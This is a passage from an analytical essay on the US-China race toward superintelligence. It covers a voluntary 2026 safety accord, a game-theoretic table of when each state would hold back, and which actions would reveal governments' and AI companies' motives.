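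In September 2026 Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on what the administration calls "Super Intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's main elements as internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord isn't legally binding, although *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) reports that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord is meant to make companies race more carefully, which might lower p in the race models, but it isn't an agreement to hold back, and it doesn't include China.

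A government may neglect a danger because it thinks a disaster would be tolerable or because it thinks one is unlikely. Trump's officials have given little sign of believing the risk is as high as 10 per cent. If they think it is 2 per cent, even an ordinary security seeker in their position would race alone. American policy could therefore be that of either a revisionist state that knows the danger or a contented one that dismisses it.

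Chinese officials have said more about loss of control. A 2024 official safety framework listed AI escaping human control as a risk, and in November that year Xi and Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But China gave up little by making these statements, so they are better evidence that it would discuss safety than that it would give up the prize.

Amodei and Musk, who head AI companies, continue to build AI even though both put the risk from it at 10 per cent or more. At that risk, a company may be racing only because it expects its rivals to race. If it would race even if they stopped, it must value winning highly or believe that its own AI would be much safer than average. Amodei's and Musk's public statements fit all three explanations.

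### Which players belong in the models

The evidence fits several kinds of player, and each would respond differently to an agreement. The values in the next table are invented for illustration, as they were for the original players. The third player is the ordinary security seeker, except that it expects to decline and so values the status quo 5 points less. The fourth is the revisionist, except that it expects to rise anyway and so values the status quo 5 points more. The last two columns show the lowest risk of disaster at which each player would hold back if its rival did too.

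| Possible player | V | L | D | Without inspection | With prompt inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, content with its present lead | 1 | −10 | −20 | 5% | Any risk |
| China, wanting Taiwan and little else | 3 | −10 | −20 | 13% | Any risk |
| United States, expecting to decline without AI | 6 | −5 | −15 | 29% | 3% |
| China, wanting first place but expecting to rise anyway | 15 | −15 | −25 | 38% | Any risk |
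| Either state, wanting permanent dominance | 20 | −10 | −20 | 50% | 20% |

At a risk of 10 per cent, only a United States content with the status quo would hold back without inspection. Even if Kang and colleagues are right that China's aims are limited, its claim to Taiwan might be enough to prevent a pause without inspection. With prompt inspection, every player except the one seeking permanent dominance would hold back at the same risk. The long-debated question of whether China is a status quo power may therefore matter less for an AI agreement than whether either government wants permanent dominance.

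The United States has publicly stated something close to that aim for AI more plainly than China has. Doshi's documents are stronger evidence of China's wider ambitions, but those ambitions do not depend on winning a race to superintelligence. A model could reasonably start with a leading state that fears defeat and also wants a lasting lead, and a laggard that has real but limited territorial aims and has not yet committed to the race. It could then test how the results change if either state wants permanent dominance. The model should treat companies as separate players that profit from racing while the race is under way and can influence how dangerous their government thinks a rival's victory would be.

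Any set of values will soon be out of date. A new American president or Chinese leader could change them, as a change of leadership did in Japan in the 1930s. A breakthrough that made dominance look more achievable could also change them.

### Actions that would reveal more than words

Public statements are weak evidence of what states want, because states with different motives have reason to say the same things. Perry World House's *The Defensive Aggressor* argues that China presents itself as a predictable status quo power partly to divide the United States from its allies. A reader's comment under Pekingnology's *What Does China Want?* makes a similar point about Imperial Japan, which spoke of a "co-prosperity sphere" against Western imperialism, not of its own supremacy. American politicians can also promise dominance to please voters and donors, whether or not they have any plan to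 achieve it.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that China is revisionist. If every security seeker and 95 per cent of revisionists would say they wanted peace, hearing China say so should lower the estimate only to 49 per cent. If China instead took an action that 80 per cent of security seekers but only 20 per cent of revisionists would take, the estimate should fall to 20 per cent. That is close to the 18 per cent at which an ordinary security seeker would hold back without inspection when p is 10 per cent.

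Pekingnology, a newsletter about China, replies that a government's official statements can constrain what it does later. The Communist Party teaches schoolchildren that China does not seek hegemony and repeats the message on the evening news, so openly contradicting it would hurt its leaders politically. This is a reason to take the message somewhat seriously, but a government that controls the news can also present an act of expansion as self-defence.

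How the United States acts while China holds back would be better evidence of what it wants. If American officials came to accept that the risk was at least 10 per cent and had good evidence that China was not racing, but still pressed ahead, fear of a current rival would not explain their choice. They might still be preparing for a rival that could start later, as Aschenbrenner recommended. An offer to accept verified limits that let China catch up would therefore be stronger evidence of American aims than a promise to use a lead responsibly.

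A Chinese move to nuclear-style secrecy would count against the judgement of Rendall and colleagues, though fear of American sabotage could also explain it. The terms China demanded in return for restraint might reveal more. A government that mainly wanted security and growth could be satisfied with verified limits on American military AI and a share of the economic benefits. If China rejected generous terms like these and insisted on freedom to act as it chose over Taiwan, or on keeping the option of developing superintelligence itself, that would show it wanted more than protection.

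Companies' motives may soon be easier to test. An executive who races only because competitors would otherwise win should welcome binding rules that slow every company equally, including foreign ones, while one who races for profit or power would prefer voluntary promises. If the White House tries to turn the September accord into law, the companies' lobbyists will have to take a position on it. The provisions they ask Congress to remove will be better evidence of those motives than their chief executives' signatures on the accord.
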